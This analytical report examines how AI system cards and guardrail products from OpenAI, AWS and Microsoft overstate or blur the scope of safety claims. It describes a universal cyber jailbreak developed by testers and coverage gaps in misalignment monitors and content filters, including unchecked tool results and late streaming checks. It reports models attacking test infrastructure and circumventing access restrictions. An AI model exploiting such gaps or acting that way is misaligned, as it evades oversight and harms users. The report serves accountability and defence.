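OpenAI published the card on 23 April 2026 and updated it the next day with more information about API safeguards. In its update note, OpenAI mentions new information rather than new safeguards, so the API may have had the same protections all along. OpenAI did not mark the added passages, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to find them.

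### Testing the version that customers get

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards before release. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many forbidden requests. It succeeded with every malicious request OpenAI provided, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem.

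In the next part of the card, OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns", which were separate tests by other outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI does not say there whether the final safeguards also stop the institute's attack. They may well, since OpenAI made its changes after learning of the attack, but the only independent result in the card for that attack shows it succeeding. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing enough for readers to work this out, because it could have reported only the campaigns that ended well.

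SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, finishing two weeks before the launch. OpenAI acknowledges that these checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model", and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final version. SecureBio also ran the tests with the biological content filters turned off. That makes sense for measuring what the model knows, because a filter would hide some of the answers, but the results don't show how well the filters work.

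### Astra with and without its safeguards

In the Astra card, OpenAI gives the configuration for many of its safety tests, and it varies from one part of the card to another:

| Test | Configuration |
|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests based on real use | The model without system-level safeguards |
| Jailbreaks | The model without its production safeguards, such as classifiers |
| Respecting restrictions during a task | The model without system-level safeguards |
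| Honesty about its own work | No standard developer prompt, which all of OpenAI's own products include |
| Requests from users under 18 | Protections for under-18s switched on |
| Hidden instructions, tested by Gray Swan | A checkpoint with safeguards enabled |
| Accidental harm in workplace software | Both with and without instructions on when to ask for confirmation |

Testing the model alone shows whether it behaves acceptably when the other layers fail. It also makes the results easier to apply to several paths, since they share the same weights. But ordinary customers can't switch off OpenAI's production safeguards, so these scores don't measure a product they can buy. They should usually see fewer failures than the card reports, if their path has the extra safeguards and those safeguards work.

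The workplace test is more useful to a customer because OpenAI ran it with and without a "confirmation policy", which told the models when to stop and ask the user, for example before making a purchase. The models worked in email, messaging, sales and other applications, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes more likely. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate was much lower without the policy and fell less with it, from 3.4% to 3.0%.

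The policy helped with some kinds of failure but not others. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3% with the policy, but its rate of leaking data was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. OpenAI describes the version with the policy as the default for users. On the API, OpenAI let developers write their own confirmation policy for GPT-5.5, and neither set of figures would show a developer how Astra behaves under a policy that OpenAI never tested.

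Some of the most carefully limited claims in the card concern cheating. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. It chose some of the hardest problems and placed a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the equipment 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time.

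OpenAI says the result of zero is limited evidence about other tasks and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test involved two planted services in unusually difficult challenges. In another test that supports this caution, Astra tried to get around restrictions in 19% of runs when it met an access-denied error or a similar warning during office work, compared with 64% for Sol. These were mostly low-stakes situations, and OpenAI thinks its other safeguards would plausibly stop many of the attempts.

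In the summary, OpenAI calls Astra "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". Both tests support that comparison, but the summary omits the 19%. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI explains only later in the card that the simulation is mainly a guide to risk inside the company, because its employees' work differs from its customers'.

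### What changed after publication

The Astra card begins with a change log, which makes its claims easier to date. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded its discussion of what the alignment tests can't show, including the point that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Launch-day readers therefore had less warning about results like the zero on ExploitGym.

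The card's own summary now ends its item on alignment with a sentence referring readers to the limits of the evidence, including evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. OpenAI's standalone overview, dated 3 September, has the same item without that sentence, so someone who shares the overview passes on the favourable comparison without the warning.

On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration. Neither the log nor the note above the table includes the old scores or identifies the faulty setting. Anyone who had quoted the original scores would have to find an old copy of the table to see how much the scores had changed.

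Even the corrected scores need a description of how OpenAI calculated them. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, so OpenAI deducts points for length. On the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment, so the deduction is (3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 × 1.47, or about 3.5 points, which leaves the published 64.7. Comparing that figure with another model's unadjusted score would understate Astra's relative performance.

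The same day, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests. The main text keeps Astra's results on the old versions and an appendix has its results on the new ones, so a test's name alone no longer identifies a score. OpenAI also added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later one on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Within a month, the card had gone from covering one model to covering three and an agent product. A citation of the GPT-6 Astra card is now imprecise unless it gives the section and date.

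Customers may find it hard to match the card to the model they are using. OpenAI's developer page says that snapshots let them fix a particular version so that its behaviour stays consistent. The only snapshot it lists for Astra is "gpt-6-astra", which has no date. Moshood and colleagues tested the GPT-5.5 snapshot "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", which anyone could match by date to the card published that day.

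### One headline checked against the documentation

OpenAI's headline claim is that its misalignment monitor covers "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment, where inference means running the model to produce an output. Customers can check this claim against OpenAI's more detailed documents.

Besides the card, two pages describe what the monitor does. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* is a guide for developers, and OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* is a help page for customers. On the Responses API, the monitor's powers depend on whether a request preserves the context of the conversation. It can do so by keeping the model's earlier reasoning available, by using a WebSocket (a connection that stays open), or by using OpenAI's method of compacting a long conversation. Together with the card, these pages give the following picture:

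| Path | Does the monitor check it? | What can the monitor do? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex, run by OpenAI | Yes | Pause or end the conversation. Users can sometimes review the findings and continue, but not on mobile or with zero data retention |
| Responses API, context preserved | Yes | Block further work. The conversation cannot resume |
| Responses API, context not preserved | Yes, according to the card and developer guide | Send an alert if the customer has set up a system to receive it, but not stop the conversation automatically |
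| Chat Completions API | No, though other safety checks apply | Nothing |
| Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure | OpenAI's descriptions of the monitor do not mention them | Not stated |

The gap at Chat Completions does not contradict the literal wording of the headline. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, so Astra does no tool-using work on Chat Completions for the monitor to miss, at least on OpenAI's own service. However, a reader needs this separate developer guide to confirm that.

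The documents are inconsistent about Responses API requests that don't preserve context. In the card and the developer guide, OpenAI says that it monitors these requests but cannot stop the conversation. On the help page, it says that it monitors Responses API requests "when either persisted reasoning, WebSockets, or OpenAI's compaction is used". Taken literally, this means that OpenAI doesn't monitor the other requests, which would make the headline false. The help page is for people whose conversations OpenAI has stopped, so it probably covers only the requests that the monitor can stop. The card and the developer guide are more explicit and probably right, but customers shouldn't have to guess which document is correct.

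The developer guide and the card also differ, in a smaller way, on compaction. The guide includes it among the methods that let the monitor block further work. The card mentions only persistent reasoning and WebSockets, so a reader would conclude that the monitor can't stop a request that uses compaction alone. Application developers should follow the guide because its list is fuller.

The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so the word "monitoring" may also suggest more protection than the system gives. OpenAI warns that an action may be complete before the monitor raises a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. An alert marked as paused confirms only that the system registered a block, so the customer still has to check whether the work stopped. The monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work, so OpenAI tells developers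 to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for important actions.

An alert may not include a reason if the customer has zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not keep the content of requests. The customer might then know that the monitor stopped its agent but have to work out why from its own records.

### Astra through a reseller

OpenAI also offers Astra through Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, but it is unclear whether OpenAI counts these as part of its external deployment. AWS's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* describes automated safeguards that "monitor misuse in real time" and can pause or stop activity, but it does not mention misalignment.

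OpenAI treats misuse and misalignment as separate problems and monitors them with separate systems. A person who asks for help attacking a power station is misusing the model. If the model deletes a customer's files when asked only to sort them, it is misaligned, but the request contains nothing that a filter for dangerous requests should flag. AWS's description is therefore not evidence that the misalignment monitor runs on Bedrock.

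OpenAI's guide to its models on Bedrock makes it less likely that OpenAI runs the monitor there itself. According to the guide, AWS does not share the content of requests or responses with OpenAI under the default data-retention setting or with retention turned off, so OpenAI could not examine those conversations on its own servers. The guide's feature list dates from July 2026, before Astra, but this rule is a general one. AWS could run the same monitor inside Bedrock, but its launch post does not say it does.

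The reason for not worrying about Chat Completions may not apply on Bedrock either, because OpenAI's rule about tools describes its own API. AWS's model card for OpenAI's Astra lists Responses, Chat Completions and an interface called Converse as supported. Bedrock customers would need AWS to confirm that the rule applies there too.

Even a product's name may not identify how a user reaches the model. According to AWS, customers can set up Codex to use Astra through Bedrock, so the claim "OpenAI monitors Codex" could be true for someone who signs in through ChatGPT but uncertain for a colleague who uses the same program with an Amazon account.

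Data handling also differs between developers on the same cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days if a classifier flags it, so that automated systems can look for abuse. The gpt-oss models are exempt. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* reports that customers who use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which can keep them for 30 days and have people review them.

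Securosis objects that this arrangement ends Bedrock's neutrality between customers and model developers, a reasonable concern for a company that chose Amazon to keep its data there. But the arrangement also lets Anthropic look for misuse in traffic it could not otherwise check. Data-retention terms are therefore part of the configuration, and anyone making a claim about monitoring on Bedrock has to specify whose model it concerns.

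OpenAI could rewrite its headline about Astra to match what it has disclosed:

> On our own services, we monitor all of Astra's tool use for misalignment, in ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API. The monitor can stop a conversation, except on Responses API requests that do not preserve context, where it can only send alerts. A harmful action may finish before the monitor responds. This monitor does not cover Chat Completions, where Astra cannot use tools.

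This is longer than the original sentence but short enough for a summary. OpenAI would need to add a sentence about Bedrock and Azure, which nobody outside the companies could write from these documents. It would also have to correct the help page, which conflicts with the old headline and would conflict with the new one.

### Giving each configuration a name

Anthropic sells two configurations under different names, Fable and Mythos, so a Fable customer can see that a result for Mythos comes from a different configuration. But the name Fable covers both claude.ai and the API, and results can still differ between them.

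OpenAI uses the name Astra for several configurations. Most people get the standard one. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk can get a more cautious version, which scored 0.977 for safe responses under a biology policy that restricts a wider range of requests. Vetted defenders can get Daybreak Blue, which makes Astra far more willing to write proof-of-concept exploits. With Daybreak Blue, Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of cyber requests that go beyond the programme's purpose.

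OpenAI generally labels these results clearly in the card, but they can mislead when someone repeats them elsewhere. "Astra scored 0.977 on biological safety" sounds like a fact about the product everyone uses, but it describes a configuration that OpenAI reserves for higher-risk situations. "Mythos completed the task" carries less of this risk because the name prompts listeners to ask what Mythos is.

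The developer of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss can't name the final configuration because other people will create it. The user of an app built on gpt-oss therefore depends on what the app's maker chooses to publish.

### Which claims can outsiders test?

Describing a configuration precisely can make a claim harder for outsiders to check. Moshood and colleagues encountered this when they looked for testable claims in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They used software to select 178 candidate statements on self-harm, violence and bias, and three of the researchers read each one. They kept 56 as safety claims and judged that prompting the model could provide evidence on 29 of those.

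Prompting could not test the other 27 claims. Eighteen concerned the model's internal behaviour or a testing process that outsiders could not reproduce. Six described one component or configuration separately from the rest of the system, and no prompt could objectively settle the remaining three. Prompting could test 20 of the 31 claims in Anthropic's card but only 9 of the 25 in OpenAI's.

A claim that customers can't test can still be useful. "Without its production safeguards, the model refused 98% of these requests" has a much clearer scope than "the model is safe", but customers who can't remove the safeguards can't repeat the test. Much of the Astra card consists of results like this, for which customers have to trust OpenAI or rely on testers with special access, such as UK AISI.

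Checking a testable claim also requires suitable prompts. The researchers used SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests, and found at least one relevant prompt for 17 of the 29 claims. A prompt on the same topic as a claim was not necessarily a suitable test of it. For example, one claim was that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so a model that complied with such a request would confirm the claim. The benchmark's prompts could not test the other 12 claims, so a high score on it would not be evidence for them.

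The two models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. Moshood and colleagues then tried 1,836 reworded versions, which produced the 312 apparent failures. People confirmed only 19 of these. In 159 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so the model may have been right to answer. In another 135, the intent had survived or might have survived, but reviewers decided that the model had not really complied in 94 of them.

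In a sample of 150 reworded prompts, 134 kept their harmful intent, compared with only 88 of the 312 that the judges flagged as failures. The share was lower among the flagged prompts because a model is more likely to answer a prompt that has accidentally become harmless. Checking only a random sample of prompts would therefore have made the 312 apparent failures look much more reliable than they were, so people have to check the failures directly.

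The figure of 19 could also be too low, since the reviewers looked only at cases that the judges had flagged and so missed any harmful answer that the judges mistook for a refusal. The researchers used no system prompt and ran GPT-5.5 at its default, medium level of reasoning. Their results are good evidence about the models in that configuration but weaker evidence about claude.ai or ChatGPT, which add their own instructions.

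Their bias example shows how much can depend on a single clause. Anthropic states that Opus 4.8's habit of abstaining "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", but the model refused to list slurs against Black people and then listed slurs against Asian Americans, suggesting that the list could be useful for education or content moderation.

Moshood and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence comes from a discussion of BBQ, but argue that its last clause makes a broader claim, which the list of slurs contradicts. The grammar supports Anthropic, because the subject of "does not produce" is the habit of abstaining, and a model that lists slurs has not abstained. But someone who saw only the last few words quoted elsewhere would reasonably take them as a statement about the model in general. The list is a failure under either reading.

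The researchers' main result does not depend on this example. They found counterexamples to six of the nine claims they could test by looking for lost refusals. The disputed sentence was the only one of the nine about bias, and without it the result would be five of eight.

The same problem of interpretation affected other claims. The three researchers, who had all studied the same sentences closely, measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.912 when deciding whether a statement was a claim, but only 0.457 when deciding whether a failure to refuse would count against it.

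## What do guardrail products cover, and what do their vendors claim?

A business that builds an app on another company's model often adds a guardrail. Amazon sells Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, and Microsoft sells Azure AI Content Safety, which also supplies the filters in Foundry, its service for running models and agents. Both companies are fairly open in their technical documents about what the filters skip, which can include most of the traffic between an agent and its tools. Their advertising is vaguer. Amazon's best-known claim is that its filters block "up to 88%" of harmful content, a phrase that omits the test used and how much harmless content the filters also block.

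### Where the filter sits in a request

According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a chatbot's guardrail first checks the user's input against every policy the developer has switched on, such as a filter for hateful content or a list of banned topics. If the input fails, Bedrock returns a message prewritten by the developer and discards anything the model has generated. If it passes, the guardrail also checks the model's answer. Bedrock then delivers the answer unchanged, masks personal details in it, or replaces it with another prewritten message.

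An agent exchanges more messages than this, because the model sends instructions to tools and gets results back before it answers. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a guardrail attached to a Converse request does not check the developer's tool descriptions, the arguments the model writes when it calls a tool, or the results that come back. Guardrails also skip a model's reasoning, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

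Suppose a travel company's agent uses a tool to read a hotel's web page and then emails the hotel. The page arrives as a tool result, so the guardrail does not check it for hidden instructions. The email leaves as a tool-call argument, so a filter for card numbers would miss a card number in it. The guardrail would check the agent's final message to the customer, but that message might say only that the agent has contacted the hotel. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same weakness in judging an agent by its final reply.

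Developers can close these gaps with extra code, but any step where they don't call a check stays unchecked. AWS's ApplyGuardrail operation checks any text a developer sends it, without calling a model. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a newer interface that runs chosen checks at any step of an agent's work. It returns severity and confidence scores, which the developer's own code uses to block, retry or just keep a record.

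A developer can also narrow the checks by accident. Bedrock lets developers tag part of a message for checking, such as the newest question in a long conversation. Once they tag anything, the guardrail skips untagged text in the other messages. Many developers will need tags, because AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* says they are required for detecting prompt attacks (attempts to override the model's instructions or safety training). A developer who tags the user's question but forgets to tag a retrieved document would leave the document unchecked.

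Bedrock can report how much of a text its guardrail checked. In AWS's example of a guardrail that bans heavy metal music, it checked 39 of 72 characters. A developer who recorded this ratio would notice if it suddenly dropped. But the report also contains any personal details that the guardrail masked, so AWS advises developers to keep the report out of their ordinary logs.

AWS's instructions for Converse are inconsistent in places. A table lists system prompts among the text that guardrails check, but AWS later says that they check a system prompt only if the developer tags it. AWS also says that guardrails skip untagged text "entirely", then gives an example in which a word filter still checks it. A developer could check both points in a few minutes by putting a banned word in an untagged system prompt and in other untagged text.

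Microsoft's design covers more of an agent's work. Foundry can check the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are in preview and work only for agents built with Microsoft's own agent service. The developer also has to add them to the agent's guardrail, which completely replaces the one on the underlying model. A company could therefore set strict filters on its model and lose them by giving the agent a looser guardrail.

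Software from a third company can change the scope again. Kong sells a gateway that passes traffic between apps and models, and its *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* explains how to connect the gateway to Amazon's filters. AWS's product can check both inputs and outputs, but Kong's connection checks only inputs by default, so a customer who wants to catch harmful answers has to change that setting.

### Checking an answer while the user reads it

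Chat services usually display an answer as the model writes it. A guardrail can check each piece of text before the user sees it or afterwards. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* lists checking first as the default. In the faster, asynchronous mode, the guardrail blocks the rest of an answer once it finds a problem, but the user may already have read the harmful part. This mode cannot mask personal information.

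Microsoft offers a similar choice. In *Content streaming*, it guarantees that its asynchronous filter will flag offending text within about 1,000 characters. That is roughly 170 English words, enough for a home address or a dangerous dose. Microsoft recommends that the app then remove the displayed text, which helps only if the user has not already read or copied it.

Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over what its models write, but warns that text flagged late as protected material might not qualify. A developer who switches to the faster streaming mode to make an app feel quicker could therefore lose some of this protection without realising it.

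OpenAI describes the same trade-off for its Guardrails software, which developers can add to their own apps. *Streaming vs Blocking* calls the streaming option "Fast but Less Safe" and says the software waits for every check by default. Amazon and Microsoft hold back streamed text by default, while OpenAI's software does not stream unless the developer switches streaming on. "Our guardrail checks every answer before users see it" fairly describes all three defaults if the developer has connected the output check, but it is false if the developer chooses the faster option.

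The size of each piece of text checked also matters. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default interval of 50 characters between checks. A longer interval means fewer checks of larger pieces. Kong warns that smaller pieces allow quicker rejection in its gateway but may need more calls to the guardrail.

### Which content, languages and models?

AWS and Microsoft categorize harmful content differently, and each has its own limits on images, languages and models. Most models on Bedrock can use its filters, and AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists the exceptions. The main sources on Microsoft's filters are its Foundry documents, *Image Operations* and *Transparency Note*, whose 2024 version describes what each Content Safety check covers. For languages, AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock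 Guardrails* (2025) announced the current choice of two tiers, and Microsoft lists the languages it has tested.

| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with separate checks for prompt attacks |
| Harmful images | All six categories in four regions; only hate, insults, sexual content and violence in preview regions | The same four categories as text; the check on an image and text together covered only hate in 2024 |
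| Image limits | PNG or JPEG, up to 4 MB and 8,000 × 8,000 pixels | Up to 4 MB and 2,048 × 2,048 pixels |
| Audio and video | No images with embedded video; several speech and video models cannot use guardrails | No filtering for audio models such as Whisper |
| Languages | English, French and Spanish by default; more than 60 on the higher tier | Eight trained and tested; others may work less well |
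| Tool calls and results | Not checked by a guardrail attached through Converse | Checks available in preview for some agents |
| Retrieved documents | Checked when they are part of the prompt, unless the developer tags only other text | A check for attacks hidden in documents is available |
| Starting state | No guardrail until the developer attaches one; image checks start switched off | A default guardrail on models in Foundry |

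The categories overlap less than the table might suggest. Microsoft has a separate category for self-harm, but AWS does not, and the descriptions of AWS's six categories do not mention it. A mental-health charity using AWS might therefore have to define self-harm as a banned topic and test it.

Microsoft's documents also give different limits on text length. In its 2024 note, Microsoft limits each text check to 1,000 characters and says shorter text gives more accurate results. *Text Operations*, its technical reference for the September 2024 version of the interface, allows 10,000. A developer could use the larger limit, but accuracy measured on short messages may not hold for a long report.

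The word "High" has nearly opposite effects in Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Bedrock's settings depend on how confident the filter is that content is harmful. At High, the filter blocks anything it flags with even low confidence, and at Low, only what it flags with high confidence. Foundry's settings for harmful content depend on severity. At Low, the filter flags mildly harmful content and anything worse, and at High, only the worst. A cautious customer should therefore choose High in Bedrock and Low in Foundry.

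Microsoft's labels make this mistake easier. In the Foundry overview, Microsoft calls Low "Least restrictive" and High "Most restrictive", which is backwards, given its description of what each level flags. A customer who trusted the labels could choose the weakest filter, thinking it was the strongest. Even from an honest company, "We run content filters on High" would be a poor safety claim, because readers who didn't know the product couldn't tell what it meant.

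Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has a default tier, Classic, and a newer one, Standard. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes Standard as more robust against prompt attacks, and says it also catches harmful content hidden in code, such as in comments or variable names. Standard can send requests to other regions for processing, so customers that must keep their data in one place may be unable to use it. Within Standard, AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* classes Arabic and Vietnamese as "Optimized and supported" but Welsh and Urdu only as "Supported".

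Microsoft's claims about language coverage differ more sharply between its catalogue and its technical documentation. The catalogue entry, *Azure AI Content Safety*, last updated in September 2024, advertises support for more than 100 languages. In the documentation, Microsoft says that it specifically trained and tested the main filters in eight languages and that quality might vary in others. It adds that some features, including the check on whether an answer is grounded in its sources, work only in English. Both statements can be true if "support" means that the filter accepts the text. But a business serving Somali speakers would care whether the filter detects harmful text in Somali, especially since some models refuse far fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English.

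### The same filter on a different endpoint

Bedrock has two endpoints, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, which use the same underlying software to run models. Guardrails are available only on bedrock-runtime, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's built-in web search, however, is available only on bedrock-mantle. Developers whose agents use this search can still send the user's question and the final answer to ApplyGuardrail, but they probably cannot check the search results before the model reads them, because AWS runs the search itself.

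Using the bedrock-runtime endpoint may not be enough to ensure that a guardrail applies. The endpoint accepts several request formats, including OpenAI's Responses format, but AWS's page on guardrail support lists only AWS's own InvokeModel and Converse operations and their streaming versions. Customers who use the Responses format should test whether a guardrail applies or ask AWS.

Support also varies by model version. Unsupported models include GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. TwelveLabs' video model Pegasus 1.2 supports guardrails, but Pegasus 1.5 does not, so customers who upgrade could lose their filter. AWS handles this fairly safely, because a request that names a guardrail fails with an error if the model does not support it. But the same request succeeds without the guardrail, so a developer in a hurry might remove it.

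AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails and recommends that customers keep testing. These updates are useful against new attacks, but the version number that a customer gives its guardrail identifies only the settings, not the filtering models. A test result from March may therefore describe a filter that AWS has since replaced. Under Common Criteria, by comparison, a vendor has to report a change to a certified product before the certificate can cover the new version.

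### What does "up to 88%" mean?

AWS introduced its figure in March 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) says the safeguards help customers "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content". AWS also put the figure in the headline of its longer launch post, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails image content filters provide industry-leading safeguards* (2025), and repeats it on the product page. None of these statements identifies the dataset, the filter strength, the split between text and images, or the false alarm rate.

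"Up to" makes the figure even harder to interpret, because it might be the result for the easiest category, the strictest setting, or the best of several datasets. A customer whose filter blocked 50% would not have disproved it. The figure is also of little use for judging the product as delivered, because the image filter is off by default.

In another announcement, AWS describes the same feature as filtering harmful content "with up to 88% accuracy". Accuracy and blocking rate are different measures. Suppose a filter is tested on 500 harmful items and 500 harmless ones, and it blocks 380 of the harmful items and none of the harmless ones. It classifies 880 of 1,000 items correctly, so its accuracy is 88%, but it blocks only 76% of the harmful content. AWS's two descriptions could therefore refer to different levels of protection, and a buyer cannot tell which measure AWS used.

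The product page also advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for Automated Reasoning, a feature that checks answers against a set of logical rules. This figure is for identifying correct answers, such as a chatbot's accurate statement of a company's leave policy. It does not cover blocking hateful or violent content, but a salesperson could easily shorten it to "99% accurate guardrails", which would wrongly suggest that it does.

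Microsoft is more cautious about numbers. It says in its 2024 note that there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" because results depend on the customer's use and data. This avoids a misleading headline figure but gives buyers no figure for comparing products. Microsoft could publish results on several named datasets and still warn customers that their own would differ. On its marketing page, *Foundry Safety*, it promises to "detect and block" the four kinds of harmful content but gives no error rate for that claim.

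Microsoft suggests that customers start their own tests with 50 examples in each category. A test of that size is a sensible way to find obvious problems, but it is too small to support a precise claim. If a filter caught 45 of 50 harmful examples, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 79% to 96%.

Customers also need to test a filter on harmless content, because one that blocked everything would catch all harmful content. Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones would stop 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes. A business might accept that for a children's app, but many would loosen the filter after complaints, and the advertised blocking rate would no longer apply.

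### How gaps in coverage lower the overall rate

A filter's overall blocking rate depends on how much of the harmful traffic it checks. If a share s of harmful requests arrives in forms that the filter checks, and the filter blocks a share b of those, it blocks s × b of all harmful requests. With illustrative figures of 60% for s and 90% for b, the filter blocks 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all harmful requests and misses the other 46%, even if the vendor's advertised 90% rate is accurate for the requests it checks.

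| Illustrative case | Harmful requests the filter checks | Blocked among those | Blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| The vendor greatly improves the filter | 60% | 99% | 59.4% |
| The developer connects half of the unchecked traffic | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Attackers move to unchecked routes | 30% | 90% | 27% |

In this example, connecting more traffic helps much more than improving an already good filter. The comparison assumes that the filter works equally well on the newly connected traffic, which a developer would have to check for images or another language. If the filter blocked only 50% of the newly connected requests, the total blocked would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 64%.

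The last row is the most worrying for a safety claim. Only the attackers have changed their behaviour, perhaps after discovering that the app does not check photographs. The filter is the same, so repeating the vendor's test would still give 90%. A developer would need to study a sample of unfiltered traffic to notice the change.

The model may refuse requests that the filter misses, so these figures are not rates of actual harm. If it refused 80% of the 46% that got past the filter in the starting case, 9.2% of harmful requests would succeed. The real share is probably higher, because a request disguised well enough to get past a filter may also be more likely to fool the model. Both stages could be weak against image requests if the filter does not check them and the model, like those tested in *MMAligner*, refuses them less often than text requests.

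### Who is responsible for the settings?

Vendors have a good argument that the deployer, the business that builds and runs the app, should choose the settings. The deployer knows its users, decides which tools to connect, and can judge which mistakes would do the most damage. Microsoft gives the example of games for children, which usually need stricter filters than games for adults. A vendor that imposed a single setting would make its product useless to some customers.

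Vendors also give deployers ways to test their choices. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which a guardrail records what it finds but takes no action. Developers can use it to count false alarms before they block real customers. A company that forgot to turn off detect mode could still truthfully say that it "uses Amazon Bedrock Guardrails", and AWS could hardly be blamed for the unblocked content.

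But vendors influence these choices through their defaults, sample code and advice. A small business with no safety staff will probably keep the default settings. On Bedrock, that means a guardrail that does not check images and is built for three languages. A developer who copied AWS's sample code for image filters would get image checks for four categories, with misconduct and prompt attacks checked only in text, although the region in the sample supports image checks for all six.

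A vendor's advice can affect whether developers are able to use its guardrails. In June 2026, AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* recommended the bedrock-mantle endpoint for new applications, while a table further down showed that guardrails did not work on it. By August, AWS had reversed the recommendation and listed guardrails among the features available on bedrock-runtime. A careful reader of the June page could have avoided the gap, but a developer who followed the main recommendation would have chosen an endpoint where guardrails were unavailable.

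Microsoft leaves less for customers to configure. It automatically applies a guardrail to models in Foundry, and for models it sells directly, only approved customers can turn off detection of the main kinds of harm. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default for those categories is to filter prompts and answers at medium severity and above. The threshold for image models is stricter, at low severity and above. Microsoft says that filtering is unavailable for certain types of model on one kind of deployment. Because the defaults are strong, customers with unusual needs, such as a news archive or a crime novelist, may have to adjust the filters before they can work normally.

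The coverage calculation suggests a fair way to divide responsibility between vendor and deployer. Only the vendor can run the same large test on every version of its filter, so it should publish the blocking rate and false alarm rate for each language and kind of input. It should also state prominently which fields and endpoints the filter does not cover. The deployer knows how its traffic divides among those inputs, and it has to connect the filter to any steps it misses and test the whole app. If the filter checks only 60% of harmful requests and the deployer advertises the vendor's 90% as its own service's blocking rate, the deployer is responsible for the overclaim, even if the vendor's test was sound.

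## What follows when a claim reaches beyond the protected path?

In January 2026, users of the social network X used the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs on a huge scale. xAI, which makes Grok and owned X, responded by restricting some routes to the chatbot but missed others, and some news outlets reported that the restrictions covered Grok everywhere. Regulators can sometimes act when a claim overstates the protection, but few laws require developers to disclose publicly which routes they protect.

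### What each restriction covered

In early January, people could reach Grok's image tools in at least four ways. They could tag the Grok account in a public post on X and get a picture in its reply, use the tools built into X, open the separate Grok app, or go to Grok.com.

Grok's public replies caused the scandal. According to The New York Times (2026), users asked Grok to remove the clothing of women and children, and the account posted the results publicly. Between 31 December and 8 January it posted more than 4.4 million images, including harmless ones, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before Elon Musk's posts about the feature. DW reports that AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, analyzed more than 20,000 Grok images and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. Neither count includes images people made privately in the app or on the website.

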